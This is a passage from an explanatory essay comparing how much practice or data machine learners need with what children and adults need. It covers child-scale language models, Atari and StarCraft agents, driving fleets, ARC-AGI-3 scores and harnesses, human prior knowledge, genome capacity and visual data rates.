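The 20 families together supplied at most five months' worth of speech at Frank's typical rate, so the flat line for world knowledge can't show what a model would learn from a whole childhood. Models trained on similar amounts of talk from different families had scores that differed by several points. Simple word frequency predicted the age at which children learn particular words at least as well as estimates based on each model's predictions.

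*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* uses a larger release of the same recordings to study differences between families. The study trained 144 models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children, and tested every model on new speech from all 16 homes. Each child's models predicted speech from that child's home better, by an average of 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of that advantage came from words absent from a model's training text, such as names and household terms, although these made up 6% of the words tested. Models trained on different families' speech learned nearly the same amount of grammar.

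At this scale, neural networks aren't clearly better than programs that count word sequences. One that counts sequences of up to five words predicted the home recordings better than GPT-2 until the training text reached between 400,000 and 1.6 million words, depending on how carefully GPT-2 was tuned. A child hears that much in about three months. Mixing more children's speech into the same 100,000 words improved prediction of the pooled recordings but had no clear effect on grammar. A low score from such a small corpus can therefore come from a poor match between training and test vocabulary as well as from a poor learner.

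### Children speed up

Frank's 2026 study measures how the gain from each new word changes as children learn. He used checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The data cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, each with at least three checklists, from three American samples, one Norwegian and one Japanese.

His model treats each word as a bucket and each time the child hears it as a drop. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. The probability P that a child says a given word depends on the child's ability θ and the word's difficulty δ:

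P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

θ = ξ + κ log(t / 18) + log H

Here t is age in months, ξ is the child's basic learning efficiency, and H is a constant for waking hours per month. The important number is the exponent κ, because the odds of saying a word, P / (1 − P), grow in proportion to t^κ. If κ is 1, each month of language experience adds the same amount to those odds throughout childhood, and if κ is greater than 1, later months add more.

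Suppose a child has a 5% chance of saying a particular word at 18 months. By 24 months, t has risen by a third. With κ = 1, the odds also rise by a third, and the chance rises to 6.6%. With κ = 11.5, Frank's estimate for one of the American samples, the odds rise 27-fold and the chance rises to 59%.

His estimates of κ for the five samples run from 10.6 to 13.3, and the fitted distribution puts 99.5% of children above 1. A model with κ fixed at 1 fits badly, predicting that children would learn some of the checklist words only at age 21. Including acceleration also improved forecasts of the next checklist for 92% of Norwegian children with five earlier ones. As learning accelerates, a child needs to hear a new word fewer times. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

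For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of conversation with children, about what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked individual words through a single training run, and also trained 180 separate models on between half a million and 24 million words. In both cases κ was about 1. The models' loss followed the scaling law with β ≈ 0.32, so each doubling of the data cut the remaining reducible loss by about 20%, however much data the model had already seen, whereas a child's proportional return rose with age.

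The measurements for children and models differ in two ways. Children were measured on saying words and models on predicting them, and Frank estimated κ per child for the children but per word for the models. To check the effect of the second difference, he applied the models' estimator to the children's data. For two of the American samples, it gave typical values of about 8 and 10, still far above 1.

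A harder problem is that t measures age. Over the first three years, children's memory improves, they process speech faster, and they get better at producing words they already understand, whereas GPT-2 keeps the same architecture throughout. The acceleration may come from this maturing or from learning to learn, as when a child uses known words and grammar to work out a new word. Frank's data can't separate the two. In earlier modelling that he discusses, letting known words help with new ones changed the timing of vocabulary growth but could not create acceleration by itself, which counts somewhat against the simplest version of the learning-to-learn explanation.

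The result also covers only small, conventionally trained models. A large model can learn an invented word from a few sentences in its prompt, but Frank's measure of training returns does not include this in-context learning. He calls acceleration a candidate explanation for the data gap. If he is right, most of children's advantage develops as they learn, and they are not especially quick learners at the start.

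### What counts as the same performance

On the grammar test BLiMP, language models can seem to need no more language than children do. Charpentier and colleagues report that some models trained on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13, do about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

But choosing the better of two sentences is an easy test, and an average over many constructions can hide the ones a model has missed. *Mind the Gap* (Chang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences such as "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of "buy". Models trained on BabyLM text only partly learned the pattern and often failed to apply it to related constructions. On GLUE, every entry in 2025 scored below people. Charpentier and colleagues also highlight a study in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children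 on conversational norms, such as staying relevant.

Models trained on human-sized amounts of language fail most clearly at learning something new from a description. Frank pointed out in 2023 that even a child who has heard little language can learn the rules of an unfamiliar board game. The models showed no in-context learning at all, which is why the BabyLM organisers gave up trying to replace some of their tests with prompts. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or roughly 2 to 4 billion words, which is 20 to 45 times what a typical 13-year-old has heard. Forming these circuits is only a first step, so matching a child's ability to learn from instructions probably takes more data than that with current methods, though it may well take much less than 290,000 times a child's data.

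The models with the largest ratios know far more than any person. A current frontier model can discuss medicine, law and particle physics in dozens of languages and write software in most programming languages. It needed some of its 25 trillion words of training text to gain that breadth, and nobody knows how many it would need to match only a teenager's general knowledge and command of one language.

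Differences in testing make the comparison harder still. Frank observes that children usually get simple tasks with plenty of help, while models get difficult written ones. He expects a gap to remain under fairer tests, since adults pass most of the exams that developers set for models despite having encountered only a tiny fraction of the text that models are trained on. Fairer tests are hard to build because most experiments with young children use toys, pictures and people, which a model trained only on text can't interact with.

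## How much more practice do machines need at games, driving and robot control?

Practice is easier to compare in games than between language models and children, because a person and a program can play the same game for the same score. The Atari agents of the 2010s, such as DeepMind's DQN, needed about 10^8 frames of a game to match a person. At 60 frames a second, that is about 19 days of continuous play. The human benchmark is a person's score after two hours of play, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so the agents needed more than 200 times as much practice.

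AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, needed far more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* works out how much from the training settings that DeepMind published. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, which at about ten minutes each come to 18 years of play. For the next 44 days, 12 agents trained by playing against one another and against earlier versions of themselves. Each processed 50,000 steps a second but used every step twice, so 25,000 of them were new. A step covered an average of 0.369 seconds of game time:

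12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10^11 seconds ≈ 13,300 years

Each of the 12 agents played about 1,100 years of StarCraft, whereas a person can become competitive in well under a year of play.

Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, 400,000 years, is thirty times higher than 13,300 years. The lower figure is easier to trust because anyone can check it against the published settings. It also implies more computation per second of play. With the lower figure, 10^23 FLOP is about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per second, or roughly a four-thousandth of the brain's estimated rate, compared with a hundred-thousandth with Cotra's.

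### Two hours of Atari

In 2020 Kaiser and colleagues proposed a test that fixes the amount of practice. In Atari 100k, an agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. It repeats every action for four frames, which makes 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, as *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) explains. Researchers then put the scores from different games on one scale:

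normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The table shows average scores over the 26 games, on a scale where pressing buttons at random gets 0% and matching the human benchmark gets 100%. Most of the older figures come from *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), which introduced the agent EMERALD, and the last row comes from *NASDAQ* (2026). The developers of EfficientZero and BBF reported the figures for those agents.

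| Year | Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | SimPLe | 33% | 13% |
| 2021 | EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| 2023 | DreamerV3 | 112% | 49% |
| 2023 | BBF | 225% | 92% |
| 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | 243% | 129% |
| 2024 | DIAMOND | 146% | 37% |
| 2025 | EMERALD | 134% | 51% |
| 2026 | NASDAQ | 93% | 34% |

*NASDAQ* gives DreamerV3 a higher mean, 125%. Most of the improvement came in one step, from SimPLe to EfficientZero. In July 2025 the EMERALD paper still named EfficientZero V2 as the leader, and both EMERALD and NASDAQ score far below it.

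EfficientZero V2 beats the human benchmark on 15 of the 26 games. Very high scores on a few of those raise its mean to 243%, and Demon Attack alone adds about 48 percentage points, so the mean does not show that it plays most of the games more than twice as well as a person. The next table combines its rounded scores with the benchmark scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

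| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 23,000 | 1,260% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 62,000 | 750% |
| Crazy Climber | 10,781 | 35,829 | 112,000 | 400% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 1,500 | 18% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |

The agents do best at games that reward quick reactions every few seconds. They do worst at games where a player has to explore a maze or go a long time without reward. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who searches a city for clues and stolen goods, and an agent that moves at random hardly ever finds any. A person already knows what a detective is looking for, and such knowledge helps, since people play much worse when experimenters disguise the objects in a game. The human benchmark beat every agent compared in the EfficientZero V2 paper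 on nine of the 26 games, including Private Eye, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man.

Newer agents have made little progress on these games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) combines BBF with an ensemble method. The combined agent scores 1,205 on Alien and 292 on Amidar, a maze game. Both scores are about 15% of the human benchmark.

The benchmark is also modest, and "superhuman after two hours" means better than somebody who has just picked up the game. On the same scale, human world records average 123,000%. An agent called LBC, which had far more than two hours to practise, averages 11,236%. When researchers instead set the world record at 100% and cap extreme scores, LBC's mean is 77%.

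### How the agents save experience

Most of the agents in the table learn a world model, a simulator of the game that they can use in place of the game itself. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The agent plays for a while and stores every screen, action and reward.
2. It trains the world model on the stored play. The model compresses a screen into a short list of numbers. From that list and a proposed action, it predicts the next list and the reward.
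3. The agent practises inside the model. DreamerV3 starts from a stored moment and plays on in imagination, while a second network estimates how much reward will follow. It then shifts towards the actions that worked out well.
4. The agent plans before it moves. EfficientZero V2 picks a handful of possible actions, imagines where each one leads, drops the less promising ones, and spends the rest of its search on those that remain.
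5. The agent goes back over old play. EfficientZero V2 searches stored positions again with its current, better model, and so learns something new from a moment it played hours ago.
6. It returns to the real game with the improved policy and collects more.

DreamerV3 relies mainly on step 3, and EfficientZero V2 on steps 4 and 5. Each step replaces real play with computation. EfficientZero simulated 50 positions before every move, so choosing its 100,000 real moves required 5 million simulated positions. Searching again from stored positions required many more.

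BBF uses a larger network than DQN and learns much more often from stored experience, without imagined play. It makes eight updates for every step of the game, while DQN made one for every four steps, so BBF makes 32 times as many updates per step. But DQN needed about 25 million steps, or some 6 million updates, to match a person, while BBF stops after 100,000 steps, or 800,000 updates. The number of steps therefore fell by a larger factor than the updates per step rose. Each BBF update takes more computation because the network is larger, so these figures do not prove that BBF used less computation in total.

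### Minecraft from recordings

Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes a long series of steps: gathering wood, making tools, mining stone and iron, and digging deep. DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to do this solely by playing the game itself, with no human play to copy.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) gave it 2,500 hours of recordings of paid players' screens, mouse movements and key presses. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from the recordings and then practised only inside that model, using events noted in the recordings as rewards. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded data, and it clearly beat earlier systems that had used a hundred times as much data. When it was given all 2,500 hours of video but mouse and keyboard data for only 100 of them, it predicted the effects of actions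 almost as well.

That last result matters most outside games, because video of people doing things is plentiful but records of their exact movements are scarce. Dreamer 4's sample efficiency is harder to judge, though. The 2,500 hours amount to more than two years of play at three hours a day. The play was also competent, so the agent could see how people get diamonds and did not have to discover it.

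### Whether imagined games count

Byrnes objects to calling machines sample-efficient when they replace real practice with simulated practice. He says AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, trained on 40 million games. If it had needed only 100 games on a real board to learn the rules and could have played the other 39,999,900 "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

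His second point is that people's mental rehearsal replaces sensory experience instead of adding to it. Somebody who plays chess in their head, or relives an embarrassing moment, has stopped paying attention to what is in front of them. A teenager therefore can't get 10,000 years of StarCraft practice by imagining games.

One commenter replied that people might also simulate situations, mostly without noticing, and perhaps orders of magnitude faster than events happen. If so, an hour of human practice would also include much imagined practice, and the machines' method would closely resemble ours. Byrnes did not find this plausible. Brains do replay recent experience in the hippocampus, but the commenter offered much faster simulation only as a tentative guess and gave no evidence of how much occurs.

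Who is right depends on what the number is for. A company with few recordings of a rare kind of accident cares about how much real experience its system needs, so it can leave imagined driving out of the count. Byrnes's way of counting is better for estimating how much computation a machine needs, because every imagined game takes computation too.

### Driving

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, as Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Waymo's driverless cars had driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its driver-assistance software switched on. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the teenager's 20 hours cover 600 miles, so Waymo's cars had driven about 300,000 times as far and Tesla's customers about 17 million times as far.

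But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel argues that even if all of that counts as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough check supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo. Sixteen years at 16 waking hours a day is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would have taken some 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many, and Waymo's would have taken under 7 million, or about 70 times as many.

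Neither ratio measures how much driving the software needs to learn. Cars cover most of these miles carrying passengers or taking their owners to work, and the software probably learns very little from another ordinary commute. But fleet miles also leave out simulated driving, which would add to the total. Waymo trains its software on billions of simulated miles in a world model that produces matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers). Tesla does much the same with a world model trained on video from its fleet. So the companies already use the technique that saved so much experience on Atari, and they still collect a great deal of data from real driving.

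According to the essay, self-driving fleets need so many miles partly because the car's computer can hold only a small network. Tesla's current hardware has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters if each takes half a byte. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, several thousand times as many. A small network generally needs more data than a large one to reach the same performance, and a car cannot carry the rack of data-centre chips that a large one would need.

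Byrnes agrees that comparing a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with Waymo's whole data set is "apples-and-oranges". To account for the person's childhood, he proposes giving a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing algorithm could then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have done this, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do.

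The essay's author doubts that it would be easier and thinks the resulting model might be too big for a car. The author puts the chance at about 60% that a hugely enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years nonstop would be almost 900 times a teenager's 20 hours of practice, but less than a fifth of a teenager's waking life. Nobody has run either experiment. A company could do so despite the limited memory in a car, by training the large model in a data centre and testing it in simulation. The size of the car's computer may explain why fleets need so many miles, but it can't yet explain why there is no large model that learns to drive in a few dozen hours.

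### Robots

The evidence for robots is thinner. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, and robots that learned from them still cannot do complex, open-ended work. Dividing the robots' hours by the person's gives a ratio of several hundred thousand or more, which would still be too low because the robots have not matched the person's performance.

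The comparison favors people, who already have decades of practice at using their hands and seeing in three dimensions and have to learn only how the controls map onto a new body. But if a person can do useful work through the robot, its motors and cameras are good enough, and the robot lacks a program that learns to use them.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the newest test of learning from practice, produces a very different result. The ARC Prize foundation launched it in March 2026 with 135 small puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things.

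An agent's score depends on how many actions it uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each completed level as the square of the ratio between human and machine actions:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)^2

If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent scores (10/100)^2, or 1%. An agent that uses fewer actions than the human baseline can score up to 115% on a level, which offsets a lower score on another level.

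ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human figures come from 458 members of the public, who spent 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but later switched to the median player because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. ARC Prize says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two people solved each one. But only 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games succeeded.

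When ARC-AGI-3 launched, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported 0.37% for the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A little later GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the models often identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, or mistook the game for one from their training data. Some completed a level without understanding it and got stuck on the next.

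Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 reached 30% two weeks later. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own and used them to keep track of the game and plan ahead. These written rules are also a world model, but one made of symbols and built within a single game.

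Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. A provider adapter instead preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows long. The table gives the standard-harness scores next to the highest scores on ARC Prize's results page. The later standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

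| Model | Standard harness | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. She also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, because GPT-5.6 had used the standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6's score in July by letting it keep its reasoning. Giving every model the same simple harness makes sense for ranking them, but the adapter is fairer for comparing them with people, because people also remember what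 they were thinking a moment ago.

The result does not require the largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder 2026) describes a system that scored 75.6 on a public leaderboard for the test in nine hours on one graphics card. It runs a compressed version of an open model with 176 billion parameters. The agent tries short bursts of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. Nobody trained its parameters on the test games, so anything it learned about those games went into its prompt and files.

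By this measure, the best machines now need no more practice than people to learn a new game, provided the game is small. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The score also counts only actions in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves without penalty. Running GPT-6 Astra through the test with the adapter cost about $19,000. ARC Prize estimates that a brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, but the two figures aren't comparable because the $19,000 also covers chips and profit.

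The agents that fail at Private Eye start with random parameters and have two hours to learn everything, including what a moving shape on a screen is likely to be. Astra was trained on a vast amount of text and other data, possibly including similar puzzle games, before it attempted ARC-AGI-3. Neither that training nor what the human players learned in childhood counts as practice in their scores.

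## How much of the human advantage comes from evolution and earlier experience?

An adult who tries an unfamiliar video game already knows, for example, that keys tend to open doors, that unsupported things fall, and that objects that look alike probably behave alike. A learner's prior is what it knows or assumes before it starts a task, and a good enough prior can make even a mediocre learner appear to learn quickly.

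Suppose a game could follow any of 1,024 sets of rules, and each test eliminates half of the remaining sets. A player who starts with all 1,024 needs ten tests to find the right one. A player whose experience with other games has already narrowed the possibilities to four needs two tests. Both players learn from each test in the same way, so the fivefold difference in practice comes entirely from what they knew at the start. An untrained network starts with less knowledge than either player. If it needs a thousand times as much practice as an adult, that ratio reflects both its lack of knowledge and the way it learns, and counting the practice more carefully won't show how much each contributes.

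### Taking knowledge away from people

Experimenters can try to isolate the effect of people's prior knowledge by making that knowledge useless. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked or handled, but kept its structure and shortest route. A different group of 120 people played each version, with no instructions except to finish as quickly as possible.

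| Change to the game | What it hides or upsets | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 1.8 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | What each object is | 4.3 |
| Dangers drawn as treats, key and door as dangers | What each object is (misleadingly) | 6.1 |
| Decoy blocks all over the platforms | Which things are worth visiting | 7.7 |
| Empty space filled with texture | Where one can stand or climb | 4.7 |
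| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | Which things work alike | 7.6 |
| Ladders that need a zigzag of key presses | How to climb | 3.6 |
| Screen turned by 90 degrees | Which way things fall | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | What the keys do | about 3 |
| All visual cues hidden at once | Objects, their uses and their likenesses | 20 |

Very general assumptions, such as that distinct objects are worth visiting, mattered more than knowing what a key is for. When every visual cue was hidden, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original game. So many players quit that the experimenters more than doubled the pay.

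The full game was too large for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game, with a curiosity bonus to encourage it to explore. Hiding what objects were, where they were, or which ones could be climbed made no significant difference to the agent. It slowed down only when objects that worked alike no longer looked alike, which nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patterns similarly wherever they appear on the screen.

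People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, while the agent took about 4 million, or 1,300 times as many. If hiding every visual cue slowed people elevenfold there too, as it did in the larger game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions. That remaining gap may not come from better learning, because the players still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow moves a figure left and that games have goals. The experimenters could hardly finish a version they had made with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

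The most useful assumptions also appear earliest in life. Infants treat objects as connected wholes by about two months and group things by similarity at three to five months. They don't become good at recognising particular objects, or at telling a step from a cliff, until around 18 months. This order suggests that the general assumptions are either inborn or easy to learn, but it doesn't show which.

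### Giving a machine human-like concepts

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did roughly the reverse and built some of people's knowledge into a program. Their agent, EMPA, starts with the idea that a game contains objects of several kinds. Some stay still, some move, and some chase or flee. When two objects touch, one may push, destroy or pick up the other, and the player wins or loses when the last object of some kind disappears. EMPA then learns a particular game as follows:

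1. It considers possible descriptions of the game and scores each one by how well it predicts what has happened so far.
2. It looks for kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch each other, and makes plans to bring them into contact.
3. It uses the most probable description as a simulator, and searches for a series of actions that wins. Partial progress, such as getting closer to a key, earns credit in the search.

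The first step is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

Here θ is a description of the game, s is the sequence of situations the agent has seen, and a is the actions it took. The last term, p(θ), is the prior. With ten kinds of objects, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games, and the agent treats them all as equally likely at first. Only about 125 yes-or-no observations could identify one game if each halved the possibilities, since 2^125 is about 4 × 10^37.

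Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They drew all the objects as plain coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. They measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, as fast as the median person, which gives it a κ of at least 0.005. DDQN, an improved version of the Atari agent DQN, took 250,000 steps to complete two levels and never finished the others. Counting only those 250,000 steps, its κ is about 0.000003, some 1,600 times lower.

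EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and higher than people's on about two-thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. The right concepts and an ordinary rule of probability are therefore enough to learn games like these at human speed, so people's speed at them is not good evidence that the brain has a far superior learning rule.

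EMPA had a lot of help. It received a list of objects and their positions, whereas DDQN and the human players had to work from the screen. Its concepts also came from the language the games were written in, so the right answer was nearly always among the possibilities it could consider. It also needed good ways of using those concepts, and it failed many games outright when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with random moves or removed parts of its planning. They leave open how much of the equivalent knowledge in people comes from evolution and how much from childhood or culture.

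### What fits in a genome

Evolution can pass on only what fits in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can take one of four forms, which is 2 bits of information:

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates how many bits it would take to list the brain's connections. Identifying one synapse's target among 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, since 2^37 is about 10^11. For 10^14 synapses, the list needs about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, even without recording how strong each connection is.

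| | Information | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 0.75 gigabytes | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, at half a byte each | 800 gigabytes | about 1,100 |
| Wiring list for 10^14 synapses | 460,000 gigabytes | about 600,000 |

Much of the genome's capacity also goes to the rest of the body, or to keeping any cell alive. So a newborn's brain can't be the equivalent of a trained language model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this point to argue against calling evolution our pretraining. He thinks evolution produced something more like good settings for the learning process, and that the equivalent of adjusting parameters still happens within one lifetime.

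But a small genome can still help a learner a great deal. A program that trains a language model can fit in a few hundred lines of code, and the human genome's 750 megabytes could hold a very elaborate one.

### Wiring rules and reward functions

Zador thinks the genome mainly holds rules for wiring. It can specify almost every connection in a worm with 302 neurons and 7,000 synapses, but a large brain has to grow from compact rules that are reused many times. He notes that colts can walk within hours and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves no time for clever learning. Deer mice raised by mothers of another species still dig their own species' kind of burrow. In people and other mammals, inborn structure often provides a framework for learning. A rat pup's brain is ready to map space the first time the pup explores outside the nest, but the content of the map depends on where the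 pup goes.

He sees training a network from random parameters as equivalent to evolution and childhood combined, and he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning."

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues tested whether so little information can carry real abilities. They trained a small "genome" network that takes labels for any two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. A genome network with about 2,000 parameters generated a network with 600,000 that recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller started at 76% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 89% after full training.

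The networks with inherited parameters started further along the same learning curve as the others but then learned no faster. A genome trained on digits did not help with pictures of clothing, although the early layers of the photograph network did help with house numbers. The experiment therefore gives more support to the part of Zador's argument about what animals can do at birth than to the part about how quickly they learn. Its compression, between about 100-fold and 1,000-fold, is also well below the 600,000-fold that a human brain would need.

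The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone offered Patel a different proposal in December 2025, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Developers usually train a network on one simple objective, such as predicting the next word. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many specific objectives into the brain, and that these switch on in different areas at different ages, forming a curriculum.

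He draws on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a learning part, chiefly the cortex, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. For example, the steering part might contain a reflex to flinch at small dark things that scuttle towards the body. Another area learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. Because the cortex has learned what spiders are, this area soon predicts a flinch at the word "spider" too, a response that evolution could not have built in. A short inherited rule thus guides behaviour in situations that no ancestor met. Patel remarks that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little of the genome.

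Marblestone's main evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain. They found far more varied and specialised cells in the steering regions than in the cortex, which we would expect if evolution had wired many separate reflexes into those regions and a more uniform learning system into the cortex. This makes the division between the two plausible, but the surveys don't measure how much data the reflexes save, and Marblestone says he doesn't know the answer.

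Dubey's experiment gives a small indication of how much a better reward can help. An agent with a curiosity bonus finished the small game in 4 million steps, while a standard agent without the bonus was still far from finishing after 10 million. The curious agent still needed 1,300 times as many actions as a person. Byrnes himself, whose theory Marblestone borrows, expects most of the gap to come from the brain's learning algorithm.

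### What children see

Children might also learn quickly because they get far more data than a count of words suggests. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for much of the 2010s and 2020s, has made this argument for several years. In the 2024 version, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* records, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

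16,000 × 3,600 × 20 million ≈ 10^15 bytes

A large language model of the time trained on about 10^13 tokens, or 2 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes per token. The child had therefore received about fifty times as much data.

The figure of 20 megabytes a second assumes that each of 2 million nerve fibres carries 80 bits a second, which is too high. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded the output cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. Each type of cell sent between 6 and 13 bits a second on average, and the 100,000 cells of a whole retina sent about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about a million such cells, so at the same rate per cell it would send nearly 9 million bits, or 1.1 megabytes, a second. This may still be too high, because Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an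 independent channel, although neighbouring cells send some of the same information. The second eye adds little, since it sees nearly the same scene.

Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports that LeCun has since lowered his figure to about one megabyte a second. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he said in 2026 that a four-year-old has seen about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text on the internet. His earlier estimate gave the child a fiftyfold lead.

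The result also depends on where in the visual system one measures the data rate. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* cites an estimate by Zheng and Meister that the light-sensitive cones of one eye gather 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. *The restless brain* gives rates of 10^6 bits a second leaving the retina and 10^4 reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The table multiplies each rate by 16,000 hours and compares the total with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens, which come to 6.6 × 10^13 bytes at two bytes each.

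| Estimate | Bits per second | Bytes by age four | Multiple of the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 10^16 | 170 |
| LeCun's 2024 figure | 1.6 × 10^8 | 10^15 | 17 |
| Human retina, at the rates Koch and colleagues measured | 9 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^13 | 1 |
| Leaving the retina, in *The restless brain* | 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 | 0.1 |
| Reaching the visual cortex, in *The restless brain* | 10^4 | 7 × 10^10 | 0.001 |

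By age 12 the totals would be three or four times higher, but the differences between the rows are much larger. Patel counts everything a person senses from birth to adulthood as tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. A hundred billion tokens is only about 300 per waking second, and DeepSeek's model would have 330 times as much data as the person. A child who looks at the same kitchen wall for an hour receives gigabytes of visual data but learns almost nothing from it. Whether children get more data than language models or much less therefore depends on how far one compresses what they see.

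### People born blind or deafblind

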